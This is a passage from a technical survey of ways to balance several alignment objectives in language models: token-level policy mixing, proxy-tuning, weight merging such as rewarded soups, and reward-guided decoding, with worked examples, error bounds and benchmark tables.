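The derivation applies to complete responses, but MOD applies the product to each next token. It then takes the highest-scoring token or keeps several partial responses in a beam search, while other systems sample from the product. Applying the product token by token ignores what can follow each token, as GenARM's rule does, and Kurennoy and colleagues show that it can give the wrong probabilities even when every policy is perfect.

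In one example, two policies both start with token 0 with probability 37.5% and token 1 with probability 62.5%. After token 0, both policies give the two possible endings equal probability. After token 1, each policy gives 90% probability to a different ending. The equal-weight product over complete responses makes all four responses equally likely, so each first token should have a probability of 50%. The token-by-token rule instead gives a probability of 62.5% to token 1, because the policies do not differ until the following token.

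Chan and colleagues found the same problem in a real model. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that suit both. The token-by-token product gave too little probability to "Carl Sagan" and too much to "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. They then scored the endings using a prompt about a favourite "physicist and author". Those scores correlated at 0.96 with the product over complete endings, but at only 0.09 with the token-by-token product.

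A system can correct the error by writing several complete responses and choosing among them with a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each token, it records the sum of the multiplied probabilities before rescaling, which is lower when the policies differ more. The product of these sums is the response's score. The system starts with the first response and considers the others in turn. It always switches to a response with a higher score, and switches to one with a lower score with a probability equal to the new score divided by the current one.

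Kurennoy and colleagues tested the correction on a small Google model, Gemma-4-E2B, with one adapter for accuracy and another for brevity. On school arithmetic problems, choosing among three responses raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens. This roughly tripled the number of tokens generated, but running the three in parallel added only 16% to 20% to waiting time. A majority vote over 17 responses was more accurate than the correction with the same 17, but its answers were longer.

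With helpfulness and harmlessness adapters, correction using 17 responses made the output slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The weighted reward fell at two of the three balances tested, and the change at the third was too small to show whether it rose or fell. Correction can lower the reward because it brings the output closer to the KL-penalised target instead of maximising reward. On this evidence, a developer who cares mainly about reward loses little by mixing one token at a time. Full correction is also impractical for long answers, since the number of responses it needs can grow exponentially with length.

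### When the tuned policies are imperfect

Real tuning never reaches the exact optimum, so Shi and colleagues also prove an error bound for imperfect policies. The KL divergence between a mixture of imperfect policies and the ideal mixture is at most 2·exp(C)·L. Here L is the largest error in any policy's log-probability for any response, compared with the perfectly tuned version, and C is an upper limit on the KL divergence between any of the policies, real or perfect, and the reference model.

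The bound grows in proportion to the tuning error L but exponentially with the distance C from the reference model. If L is 0.1, every probability is within about 10% of its ideal value, and the loss is at most 0.54 when C is 1 and 4.0 when C is 3. Policies that stay close to the reference model are therefore safer to mix.

The bound is too loose to predict the quality of a particular mixture. L covers the worst response, and over 100 tokens, errors of 1% per token in the same direction add up to an L of about 1. The theorem also assumes the exact product over complete responses, so it does not cover the error from choosing one token at a time.

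Shi and colleagues tuned three versions of Mistral-7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped training early. With the ordinary KL penalty, an equal mixture of the three averaged 59.5 over five rated qualities, compared with 59.0, 58.5 and 57.0 for the separate policies. With two other penalties from the family, the mixture scored slightly below the best single policy. The test used only 200 prompts, so differences this small are weak evidence either way.

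### Which models can be mixed?

Besides a shared tokenizer, mixing requires each policy's logits or probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which providers of closed models often withhold. The policies can differ in architecture and size. Chan and colleagues avoid the need for a shared tokenizer by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text and combining those.

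Shi and colleagues tested models of different sizes from TÜLU 2, a family of openly available models. CodeTÜLU-2-7B specialises in programming and learned from example answers alone. The two 13-billion-parameter models had DPO tuning, HH-13B for safety and Ultra-13B for general answer quality. The weights in the table are in the order code, HH, Ultra. All scores are percentages, and toxicity is the only one for which lower is better:

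| Model or mixture | Coding | Arithmetic | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU-2-7B | 41.68 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| HH-13B | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Ultra-13B | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44.0 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

All three mixtures beat each individual model on reasoning and almost eliminated toxic output. But the equal mixture of all three models scored only 21.95 on coding, about half the code model's score and lower than either general model's. The general models held two-thirds of the weight in that mixture, and one wrong token can make a program fail, so compromising between models may be especially harmful in code. An equal mixture of the code model and HH-13B scored 36.59.

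Giving the code model a weight of 0.75 raised the coding score to 45.12. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so the standard error is almost four points and the lead over the code model alone could be due to chance. The paper reports that this mixture improved reasoning, arithmetic and coding by 7.9% to 33.3%, but only relative to the code model. On arithmetic, both 13-billion-parameter models did better than the mixture.

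The experiment also goes beyond the theory, because a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model cannot share a reference model, and the code model was trained without an explicit reward or KL penalty. Shi and colleagues assume that learning from examples implicitly optimises some reward. The results suggest that the product can be useful even where the derivation does not apply, but a developer would have to find good weights by testing.

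### Small tuned models that steer a large one

Tuning a very large model once for each objective may cost too much. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tune a small model instead and transfer the effect to a large one:

logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

If tuning raised a token's logit from 1 to 3 in the small model, proxy-tuning adds 2 to that token's logit in the large model. The MOD derivation explains why this can work. Tuning the small model multiplies its probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), and multiplying the large model's probabilities by the same factor gives the result of tuning it for the same reward r.

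Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Averaged over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap to the large model's own chat version. Toxic output fell from 67% to zero. The gain was smaller in arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the large chat model. When they used a small programming model in the same way, the steered 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the small one alone on one coding benchmark and slightly worse on another, so there was little reason to run the large model.

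Shi and colleagues extend the formula to several objectives by adding a weighted sum of differences:

logits = large untuned + Σ_i w_i · (small model tuned for objective i − small untuned)

Lin and colleagues call this version MOD-w2s, for "weak-to-strong". With k objectives, it runs k + 2 models at every step. They tuned two 7-billion-parameter policies, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used them to steer a frozen 65-billion-parameter model. MOD-w2s had a smaller hypervolume than GenARM (96.6 compared with 114.8) but a higher MIP (2.94 compared with 1.81).

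Steering a large model, like other kinds of mixing, requires access to its token probabilities. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they could test only multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. Different tokenizers are less of an obstacle, because proxy-tuning can work on bytes instead of tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses this method to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The steered model consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned one.

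## How are the weights of aligned models merged, and when does that work?

Weight merging combines the tuned policies' parameters instead of their predictions. Rame and colleagues proposed this for alignment in 2023 and called it rewarded soups. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two good models could easily produce a bad one.

### The rewarded soups recipe

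All the policies start from the same pretrained and instruction-tuned model, with parameters θ_0. Developers tune one copy for each reward, in separate runs, and then compute

θ_λ = λ_1 θ_1 + … + λ_k θ_k

where the coefficients λ are not negative and sum to one. If Δ_i is the change that tuning made to policy i, this equals θ_0 + Σ λ_i Δ_i. The starting model is always present at full strength, and merging only rescales the changes. With LoRA, each change is a product B_i·A_i, and an exact merge averages these products. Averaging the B and A matrices separately would add cross terms such as B_1·A_2, which no training run produced.

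Developers choose the merging coefficients λ after training. If the user supplies a preference vector w, developers can set λ = w. Otherwise, they can try a range of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the set with the highest reward, which requires generating text but no further training. In Rame and colleagues' image-captioning tests, both methods came close to the best coefficients available.

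### Two working hypotheses

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the models on the straight line between them perform about as well as the two at the ends. The usual measure is the loss barrier. *BUMP* (2026) gives the definition that Frankle and colleagues introduced in 2020:

max_λ L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Here L is the loss (lower is better), and the two networks have roughly equal losses. A barrier near zero means they are connected.

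Rame and colleagues extend the idea to several rewards. Their first working hypothesis is that, for every reward R_k and every choice of coefficients,

R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i)

Suppose the helpfulness policy scores 4 for helpfulness and the harmlessness policy scores 1. An equal merge must then score at least 2.5 to meet the standard. This standard is modest, because a system that sent each prompt to one of the two policies at random would also average 2.5.

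The second, more demanding hypothesis is that the merged models trace out the whole Pareto front that the training procedure allows. The practical test is whether merged models perform as well as retrained ones.

Both hypotheses depend on the models starting from the same pretrained weights. A pretrained model needs only small changes to do well on a new reward, so the weights of the tuned policies stay close together. A smooth function is almost linear over short distances, so averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs.

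Networks trained separately from scratch usually fail the test. One reason is that the hidden units in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the network's behaviour, but averaging two networks whose units are ordered differently blends unrelated units. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity typically requires either shared early training or rearranging one network's units to match the other's. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have further symmetries that such a rearrangement must handle.

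### Tests against retraining

Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses on LLaMA-7B, using PPO with LoRA adapters. In both summary tasks, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factuality. The merged models lay above the straight line between the two specialised policies, as the first hypothesis requires. The second hypothesis held approximately. On their measure of the gap to an ideal point, where lower is better, merging was about 8% worse than retraining for news summaries (0.367 versus 0.340) and less than 1% better for summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 versus 1.186).

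They also tried Stack Exchange questions, film reviews and a conversational assistant, but for these tasks they retrained only for equally weighted rewards. The merged models' front passed through the retrained model's result. These tests are easier than helpfulness against harmlessness because their reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate.

Merging works less well when rewards conflict strongly. In image captioning, tuning for the METEOR metric lowered the other scores, and retraining beat merging when METEOR was one of the two rewards. Rame and colleagues expect merging to do worse with fully opposed rewards because the policies would move further apart.

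Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, tested merging for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared merged models at 11 balances of the two objectives with models retrained at five. On three Qwen models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the hypervolumes for merging and retraining differed by less than 0.004. On Qwen3.5-9B, merging reached 0.7426 and retraining 0.7409. The comparison slightly favored merging because it was measured at more points, and extra points can raise hypervolume but never lower it.

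On a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, merging led 0.624 to 0.463. That result is hard to interpret because the merged models covered a range of helpfulness scores more than five times as wide as the retrained models did, although the models at the ends of both ranges should have been the same.

### Should the coefficients equal the preferences?

Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified setting, where each reward falls with the square of the distance from its own best parameters:

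R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

The number η_i measures how steeply reward i falls. The best parameters for a preference vector w are then Σ w_i η_i θ_i / Σ w_i η_i. This is a merged model, but its coefficients are proportional to w_i η_i instead of w_i. If harmlessness falls four times as steeply as helpfulness, a user with equal weights should get coefficients of 0.8 for the harmlessness policy and 0.2 for the helpfulness policy.

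A harder problem arises when the steepness differs from one parameter to another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r_1 = −(x−1)² − (y−1)²

r_2 = −(x−3)² − 4(y+1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). With equal weights on the rewards, the best point is (2, −0.6), where the weighted reward is −2.6. Averaging the two solutions equally gives (2, 0), with a weighted reward of −3.5. Changing the merging coefficients to 0.29 and 0.71 raises this to −2.86, the highest value on the line between the two solutions. No merge reaches −2.6, because x and y would need different coefficients to reach the best point.

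Rame and colleagues put a limit on this remaining loss for two quadratic rewards. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any one parameter, and suppose that each policy beats the other by the same amount D on its own reward. With equal weights, their bound simplifies to

loss ≤ (D/4) · ((M−1)/(M+1))²

The loss is zero when M is 1, at most 9% of D when M is 4, and never more than 25% of D. The bound assumes the best possible λ, so it doesn't apply when a developer sets λ = w.

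Setting λ = w can lose utility in real models too. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that it left up to 24.7% of the attainable utility unused, with the largest gap in summarisation. A developer would be wise to check the coefficients on validation prompts even when the user's preferences are known exactly.

### The case against merging

Real networks are not quadratic, and Shi and colleagues prove that merging sometimes cannot produce the best policy, even when every tuned policy is perfect. The result covers ordinary KL penalties and most alternatives. Their proof for KL uses a small network that chooses among three responses. Each of three rewards gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the others, the reference model assigns all three responses equal probability, and β is 1.

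The network has two layers of weights, and each tuned policy uses a different hidden unit. Merging multiplies policy i's weights by λ_i in both layers, so the merged logits are λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3². A user with preferences of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs logits that rise in steps of 1/3. The smallest such logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which require coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82. These add up to 1.39, but the coefficients must sum to one, so no merge gives the right policy.

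The theorem shows that merging can miss the best policy, but not that the gap is large. In this example, setting λ = w gives the third response a probability of 42% instead of the ideal 45%.

Much larger failures are possible. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a·b. The settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 4, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. The same thing can happen in a transformer. Its attention layers multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to decide which earlier tokens matter. Reversing the signs of both sets leaves every product unchanged.

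Shi and colleagues compared merging the weights of two T5-Large models with mixing their predictions. One model was tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. Merging the models as trained worked about as well as mixing. They then reversed the signs of the query and key weights in the last two layers of one model. This did not change that model's behavior, but merging now did noticeably worse than mixing.

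### Does a shared start prevent these failures?

Ordinary tuning is unlikely to reverse signs in this way. In the two-parameter model, any continuous path from (2, 2) to (−2, −2) crosses a point where a or b is zero, so the output there is 0. Training in small steps that improve the reward would probably avoid such a point. Two runs that start from (2, 2) are more likely to end somewhere like (2.1, 2.0) and (1.9, 2.2), with outputs of 4.20 and 4.18. Averaging their weights gives (2.0, 2.1), with an output of 4.20.

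The T5 result before the sign change supports this reply, as does a check by Rame and colleagues, who doubled the training length for news summaries and image captions and found that merging still worked well. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) adds evidence from two very different training methods. Evolution strategies perturbs the parameters at random and moves them towards the perturbations that score best. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line between the resulting models, and the intermediate models often matched or beat both of the models being merged. However, both methods were used to improve accuracy on the same tasks, so the test did not involve conflicting goals.

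Merging can fail even when the models share a starting point. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) merged LoRA changes from several methods for teaching mathematical reasoning. Performance changed steadily between some pairs, but a sharp barrier appeared between a DPO model and one tuned with RIFT. The paper measured how well a model predicted the correct answer immediately after the question, which puts the DPO model at a disadvantage because it reasons at length first. The paper concludes that merging damaged the model even allowing for this. Developers who download policies tuned by different methods therefore have more reason to test the merge than those who tune every policy in the same way.

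Coefficients outside the usual range are also risky. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness policy a weight of 5 and a harmlessness policy a weight of −4 to test whether they could make a harmless model harmful. Mixing still produced fluent, harmful text, while the merged model repeated the word "Start". The policies' shared starting point keeps merged models usable in the region between them, but doesn't guarantee that models far outside that region will work.

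### Training models that merge well

Personalized Soups, introduced by Jang and colleagues later in 2023, uses merging to suit individual users' preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as using hand-written prompts to express binary preferences, such as a concise or a detailed answer. Three such choices give eight combinations of preferences, but merging can serve them all with six policies, one for each option.

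Other researchers changed the averaging formula. TIES resolves cases where two policies change the same parameter in opposite directions, and DARE drops most of the changes at random and scales up the rest. Neither helped much in Karouzos and Aletras's tests. On Qwen3.5-9B, TIES reached a hypervolume of 0.738 and DARE reached 0.745, compared with 0.743 for plain averaging. Task arithmetic, which does not require the coefficients to sum to one, reached 0.760. But one of its 25 combinations beat all the others on both objectives, so it gave users no real choice of balance between them.

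Changing the training has made more difference. Bone Soups trains each policy on a mixture of rewards instead of a single one. In the example with x and y, Xie and colleagues train one solution with reward weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and another with 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the two equally gives about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. Averaging works better here because the policies start closer to the balances that users want.

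The coefficients λ then have to account for the mixed training, so the method solves B·λ = w, where the columns of B are the training weights and w holds the user's preferred weights. With training weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a user who wants 0.6 and 0.4 gets coefficients of 0.67 and 0.33. A user who cares about only one objective gets 1.33 and −0.33, so extreme preferences put the coefficients slightly outside the range where averaging is safest.

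Xie and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, where hypervolume rose from 1.06 with rewarded soups to 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness and humour. Some of the gain may come from an extra step that pushes the merged model further from the starting model. The correction to the coefficients also mattered, since using the preferences directly as coefficients did worse than rewarded soups in question answering when the goals were factuality and completeness.

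Several methods train one system to cover all balances of preferences. Conditional Language Policy feeds the preference weights into the attention layers during training, and Panacea builds them into a low-rank adapter. *Pareto Merging* (2024) starts from existing models and learns a compact structure that produces a different merge for each preference. In a test that combined eight models, none of the standard methods' merges dominated any of Pareto Merging's. These were image models, so the result provides little evidence about balancing helpfulness and harmlessness.

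Karouzos and Aletras keep one LoRA adapter per objective but train the adapters together. Their method, LambdaMix, picks a preference vector, merges the adapters with those coefficients and generates several responses. It scores the responses with the same weights and updates all the adapters that took part. Each merge therefore gets practice at the balance it will have to serve. Their results for helpfulness and harmlessness were:

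| Base model | Hypervolume, separate training | Hypervolume, LambdaMix | Helpfulness range, separate training | Helpfulness range, LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.624 | 0.763 | 2.95 | 3.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.737 | 0.791 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.743 | 0.874 | 0.51 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.748 | 0.855 | 0.57 | 1.11 |

The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average helpfulness score as the weights change. Joint training improved both measures on every model. Training at different balances accounted for only part of the gain in hypervolume. On Qwen3.5-9B, a version that always trained with equal coefficients and equal reward weights still reached 0.820, more than half of the improvement. Its helpfulness range was only 0.12, so users' ability to steer the model came from training at different balances. All of these tests used two objectives.

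Joint training still gives a user the same coefficients for every prompt and every layer. Kong and colleagues argue that this is too rigid, because a harmless question and a dangerous one need different merges even when the user's preferences stay the same. In their method, a small network sets each layer's coefficients based on the model's internal state at that layer. An evolutionary algorithm generates many such networks and keeps those that add most to the hypervolume, and the system picks one of these for each user. This method achieved the highest hypervolume of the steerable methods they compared on all three of their tasks. But because the coefficients change during generation, the system must keep every adapter loaded and no longer produces a single merged model.

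## When would the three routes give the same output?

Guidance, policy mixing and weight merging are all meant to approximate the same target, π_w, but they act on different parts of the system. With perfectly tuned models, guidance and mixing are the same formula written in two ways. Merging agrees with them if tuning changed only the last layer, and nearly agrees if tuning changed the weights only a little. Even when all three agree, their output can differ from π_w because they usually choose one token at a time.

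### Mixing as guidance by tuned policies

The derivation of MOD passed through a guidance rule, on the left here:

π_ref · Π_i (π_i/π_ref)^(w_i) = π_ref^(1 − Σ w_i) · Π_i π_i^(w_i)

Each tuned policy serves as an implicit reward model through its ratio to the base model. When the weights sum to one, the right side is the mixing rule. Both versions then give every token the same probability, but the mixing version requires running one fewer model.

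Ideal retraining gives the same result. Shi and colleagues replace the reward models in the loss of MODPO, the retraining method that needs less compute, with these ratios. The policy that minimises the loss is then the product Π π_i^(w_i).

The base model stays in the formula when the weights do not sum to one. Xu and colleagues tested helpfulness against harmlessness by varying the exponents on the two reward models from 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness to 0 and 5. Raising a tuned harmlessness policy to the fifth power would also raise the base model's probability to the fifth power, so a system using tuned policies would have to divide by that probability four times to match.

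The ratio is also useful without any mixing. Even a perfectly tuned policy inherits biases from its starting model. Suppose the base model writes reply X 90% of the time and reply Y 10%, and Y earns one more point of reward. With β = 1, the ideal tuned policy still writes X 77% of the time. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) therefore treats the ratio of tuned to untuned probability as a token reward, and picks the token with the highest ratio among those that are plausible under the tuned policy.

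### When the reward model leaves out the base

GenARM's rule multiplies by the base model and never divides by it. The difference shows up if the same two models go into both rules. Here β = 1 and both objectives have a weight of 0.5:

| First token | Base model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mixing | GenARM's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deer" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
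| "Check" | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The correct column depends on whether the two models are tuned policies or autoregressive reward models. Tuned policies each already contain the base model, so GenARM's rule counts it twice. Autoregressive reward models contain only preferences, so mixing them would leave the base model out.

For a single token, dividing a policy by the base model and rescaling converts it into a reward model. The two policies become (0.488, 0.023, 0.488) and (0.011, 0.618, 0.371). With these reward models, GenARM's rule gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.23 and 0.54, the same as mixing.

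The distinction matters when the base model changes. Xu and colleagues point out that DPO needs a particular base model during training, while GenARM's reward model trains without one and can later guide different base models. If a developer replaced the base model in the table with a better one, GenARM's column would change, but the mixing column would not, because its policies were tuned from the old base model. Proxy-tuning gets the same flexibility from tuned policies by subtracting the small untuned model's logits, which requires running that model too. A developer who tunes policies from the base model they intend to use doesn't need either method.

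In practice, GenARM's reward model is probably not fully separate from the base model. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues started the reward model from the same fine-tuned LLaMA model that served as the base. Before any training, their rule with β = 1 would square the base model's probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, turning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Adding an untrained copy of the base model to a mixture would leave the probabilities unchanged. Unlimited preference data would remove GenARM's bias, but training a LoRA adapter for one pass over a dataset may leave some of it.

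The algebra also implies that a frozen base model with the right guidance can match any tuned policy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Merge and Guide*, which extends Bone Soups, that this failed when they traded off faithfulness against summary quality. They used a value model to guide three fixed models, one with ordinary fine-tuning and two each tuned for a single reward. Each model's results stayed in a small region however strong the guidance was, while merging a new base model for each preference covered a much wider range. They conclude that a guide can only reweight the tokens its base model offers. The exact formula has no such limit as long as the base model gives every response some probability, so the result may reflect errors in the learned values more than a limit of guidance itself.

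### When merging matches mixing

A language model's last layer usually multiplies a list of internal features, h, by a matrix W to produce the logits. Suppose tuning changed only W, so that every policy computes the same h from the same text. Then

(Σ w_i W_i) h = Σ w_i (W_i h)

The left side gives the merged model's logits, and the right side gives the weighted sum of the policies' logits, which is what mixing computes. Shi and colleagues note this exact case. A developer could create it by freezing every other layer, but that would limit what the model can learn from tuning.

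The equality fails once the features differ as well. Suppose policy 1 has features h = (2, 1) and gives one token the matrix row (1, 1), so the token's logit is 3. Policy 2 has h = (1, 3) and the row (0, 1), which also gives 3. Averaging the two logits gives 3. Averaging the rows and the features separately gives (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 2), whose logit is 2.75. The error of 0.25 is a quarter of the dot product of the difference in rows and the difference in features. If both differences were half as large, the error would be a quarter as large.

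Rame and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for whole networks. Let f(θ) be the network's output with parameters θ, and θ_λ = (1−λ)θ_1 + λθ_2. Their proof expands each policy's output around the merged weights. The two policies lie on opposite sides of θ_λ, so the first-order terms cancel in the weighted average, leaving

f(θ_λ) = (1−λ) f(θ_1) + λ f(θ_2) + O(‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²)

The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between the policies. The model with output a·b, used earlier to show how merging can fail, follows this pattern exactly. Merging (2.1, 2.0) with (1.9, 2.2) misses the average of the two outputs by 0.01, and merging (2, 2) with (−2, −2) misses it by 4. Each parameter differs 20 times as much in the second pair, so the error is 400 times as large.

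The next term in the expansion shows that the main error is also proportional to λ(1−λ). This factor is 0.25 when the coefficients are equal, but its magnitude is 20, or 80 times as large, with the coefficients of 5 and −4 that Shi and colleagues tried. This may be why their merged model only repeated one word while the mixture of the same policies still wrote fluent text.

The lemma applies to both logits and probabilities, so it covers both multiplying the policies' probabilities and averaging them. These two rules give nearly the same result when the policies are close together. If one policy gives a token 0.50 and the other 0.60, with a single alternative token, the average is 0.550 and the equal-weight product is 0.551. If the second policy instead gives it 0.99, the average is 0.745 and the product is 0.909. Merging can therefore be a good substitute for both rules only when they give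 nearly the same result.

The proof gives no figure for how close is close enough, and it covers only one prediction at a time. In a long response, one different token changes the text that every later prediction depends on, so two nearly identical models can still produce different answers to the same prompt. A fair test compares average rewards over many prompts. In Shi and colleagues' T5 experiment, merging and mixing earned about the same average reward until the researchers reversed the signs of some weights.

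One can also merge the guides instead of the policies. Xie and colleagues train one value model per objective and merge them into a single model that steers generation. They found that value models, like policies, perform well when their weights are linearly interpolated. But running the value models separately and combining their predictions gave users poorer control than merging them did.

### An error that the three routes share

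Suppose two perfectly tuned policies can each write four responses. Both open with A or B, with equal probability. After A, the first policy writes ending 1 with probability 0.9 and ending 2 with probability 0.1, while the second policy does the reverse. After B, both give each ending 0.5. A user wants equal weights:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Product over whole responses | Product token by token |
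|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ending 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| A, ending 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| B, ending 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| B, ending 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The correct mixture opens with A 37.5% of the time, because either ending after A scores poorly on one of the objectives. Token-by-token mixing opens with A half the time, because it ignores this later conflict. Kurennoy and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of error.

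Merging can make the same error. The merged model reproduces the right-hand column exactly if the two policies differ only in their last layer, and approximately in the small-movement case. Merging and mixing can therefore agree without either having reached π_w. Retraining can avoid the error because it scores complete responses, so it can learn that opening with A leads to worse results.

GenARM can make this mistake even with a single objective. Suppose policy 1 is the base model, policy 2 is the only reward model, and β = 1. Multiplying their probabilities for whole responses gives responses that open with A a total probability of 26%, but GenARM's rule opens with A 50% of the time. A policy perfectly tuned for the same reward would open with A 26% of the time. Mixing therefore avoids this error when a user puts all the weight on one objective, because it uses only that objective's policy.

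Chan and colleagues correct the error with sequential Monte Carlo. This method generates several responses in parallel and weights each by the product of the probability totals before rescaling, the same score used in the Metropolis–Hastings correction. When the weights become too uneven, it resamples the responses, so those with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

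In the example, on average four of eight parallel responses would open with A and four with B. At the second token, the combined probabilities add up to 0.6 after A (√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each ending) and to 1 after B. The A responses then account for 2.4 of a total weight of 6.4, or exactly 37.5%.

With enough parallel responses, the method converges on the product over whole responses. Chan and colleagues used ten in most of their experiments. For products, runs that came closer to the correct distribution also tended to give more right answers, so the token-level error can lower accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Shi and colleagues also list token-level decoding as a limitation of MOD.

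### Why separately learned prefix values do not add up

The same example shows why a developer cannot, in general, add separately learned values of an unfinished response. Suppose the base model gives all four responses equal probability and β = 1. The rewards that produce policy 1 are then 0.59 for its favoured ending after A, −1.61 for the other ending after A, and 0 for both endings after B. For policy 2, the rewards of the two endings after A are swapped. The exact guidance formula values a prefix at β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β). This gives A a value of 0 for each objective, the same as B, because a system serving only one objective could steer towards that objective's favoured ending. Adding the two values with equal weights also gives 0. But the two objectives favour different endings, so each ending after A has a combined reward of −0.51. The sum therefore overestimates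 the true value of A for this user, which is also −0.51.

This problem came up in robotics before it did in language models. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) combines separately learned skills, such as stacking Lego blocks and avoiding an obstacle, by averaging their value functions. It shows that the average is generally not the combined task's value function, but that the loss from using it is limited by how much the two policies diverge. The combination works best when the policies agree, or when the choices that matter for one task make no difference to the other. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the average is exact when only one step remains, which for a language model means at the last token.

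Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derive the missing term. For two objectives with weights b and 1 − b,

combined value = b · (value 1) + (1 − b) · (value 2) − C

where C measures how much the two policies will disagree later. In the example, C is −log 0.6, or 0.51, after A and 0 after B. A system can learn C without seeing any new rewards, but C depends on b, and it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two objectives. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the correction to other ways of combining rewards. It also shows that the correction is itself the optimal value function of another task, so a system can learn it by reinforcement learning.

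The plain average rewards that controlled decoding and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) use as prefix values do add up across objectives, but they leave out the effect of later guidance. In the example, A is worth −0.51 for each objective, so the weighted sum is also −0.51, which is correct for the user with equal weights. A user who cares only about the first objective gets the same −0.51, but the true value is 0 because later guidance could steer the response to the ending this user wants. Plain averages therefore make that user's system open with A 37.5% of the time instead of the correct 50%.

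## What does each route cost to train, store and run?

For a single balance of objectives, a merged model costs the least to run and policy mixing costs the most. Guidance falls in between and costs much less to train if the guiding models are small. This order changes when many users want different balances at once.

### Counting models

The table gives the counts for k objectives. A "small" model is much smaller than the base model, and a pass is one run of a model to predict the next token.

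| Method | Trained | Stored | In memory | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight merging | k policies | k policies | 1 merged policy | 1 |
| Policy mixing | k policies | k policies | k policies | k |
| Guidance, separate reward models | k small | base, k small | base, k small | 1 large, k small |
| Guidance, joint reward model | 1 small | base, 1 small | base, 1 small | 1 large, 1 small |
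| MOD-w2s | k small | base, k + 1 small | base, k + 1 small | 1 large, k + 1 small |

Lin and colleagues publish nearly the same counts but leave out the untuned small model that MOD-w2s needs for its subtraction. A retrained policy takes as little compute to run as a merged model.

### A 70-billion-parameter example

This example uses a 70-billion-parameter (70B) base model, three objectives and 7B reward models. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes up two bytes. A pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. This estimate excludes attention to earlier tokens, which adds little computation for short texts.

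| Method | Parameters in memory | Memory, full models | Memory, LoRA adapters | Operations per token |
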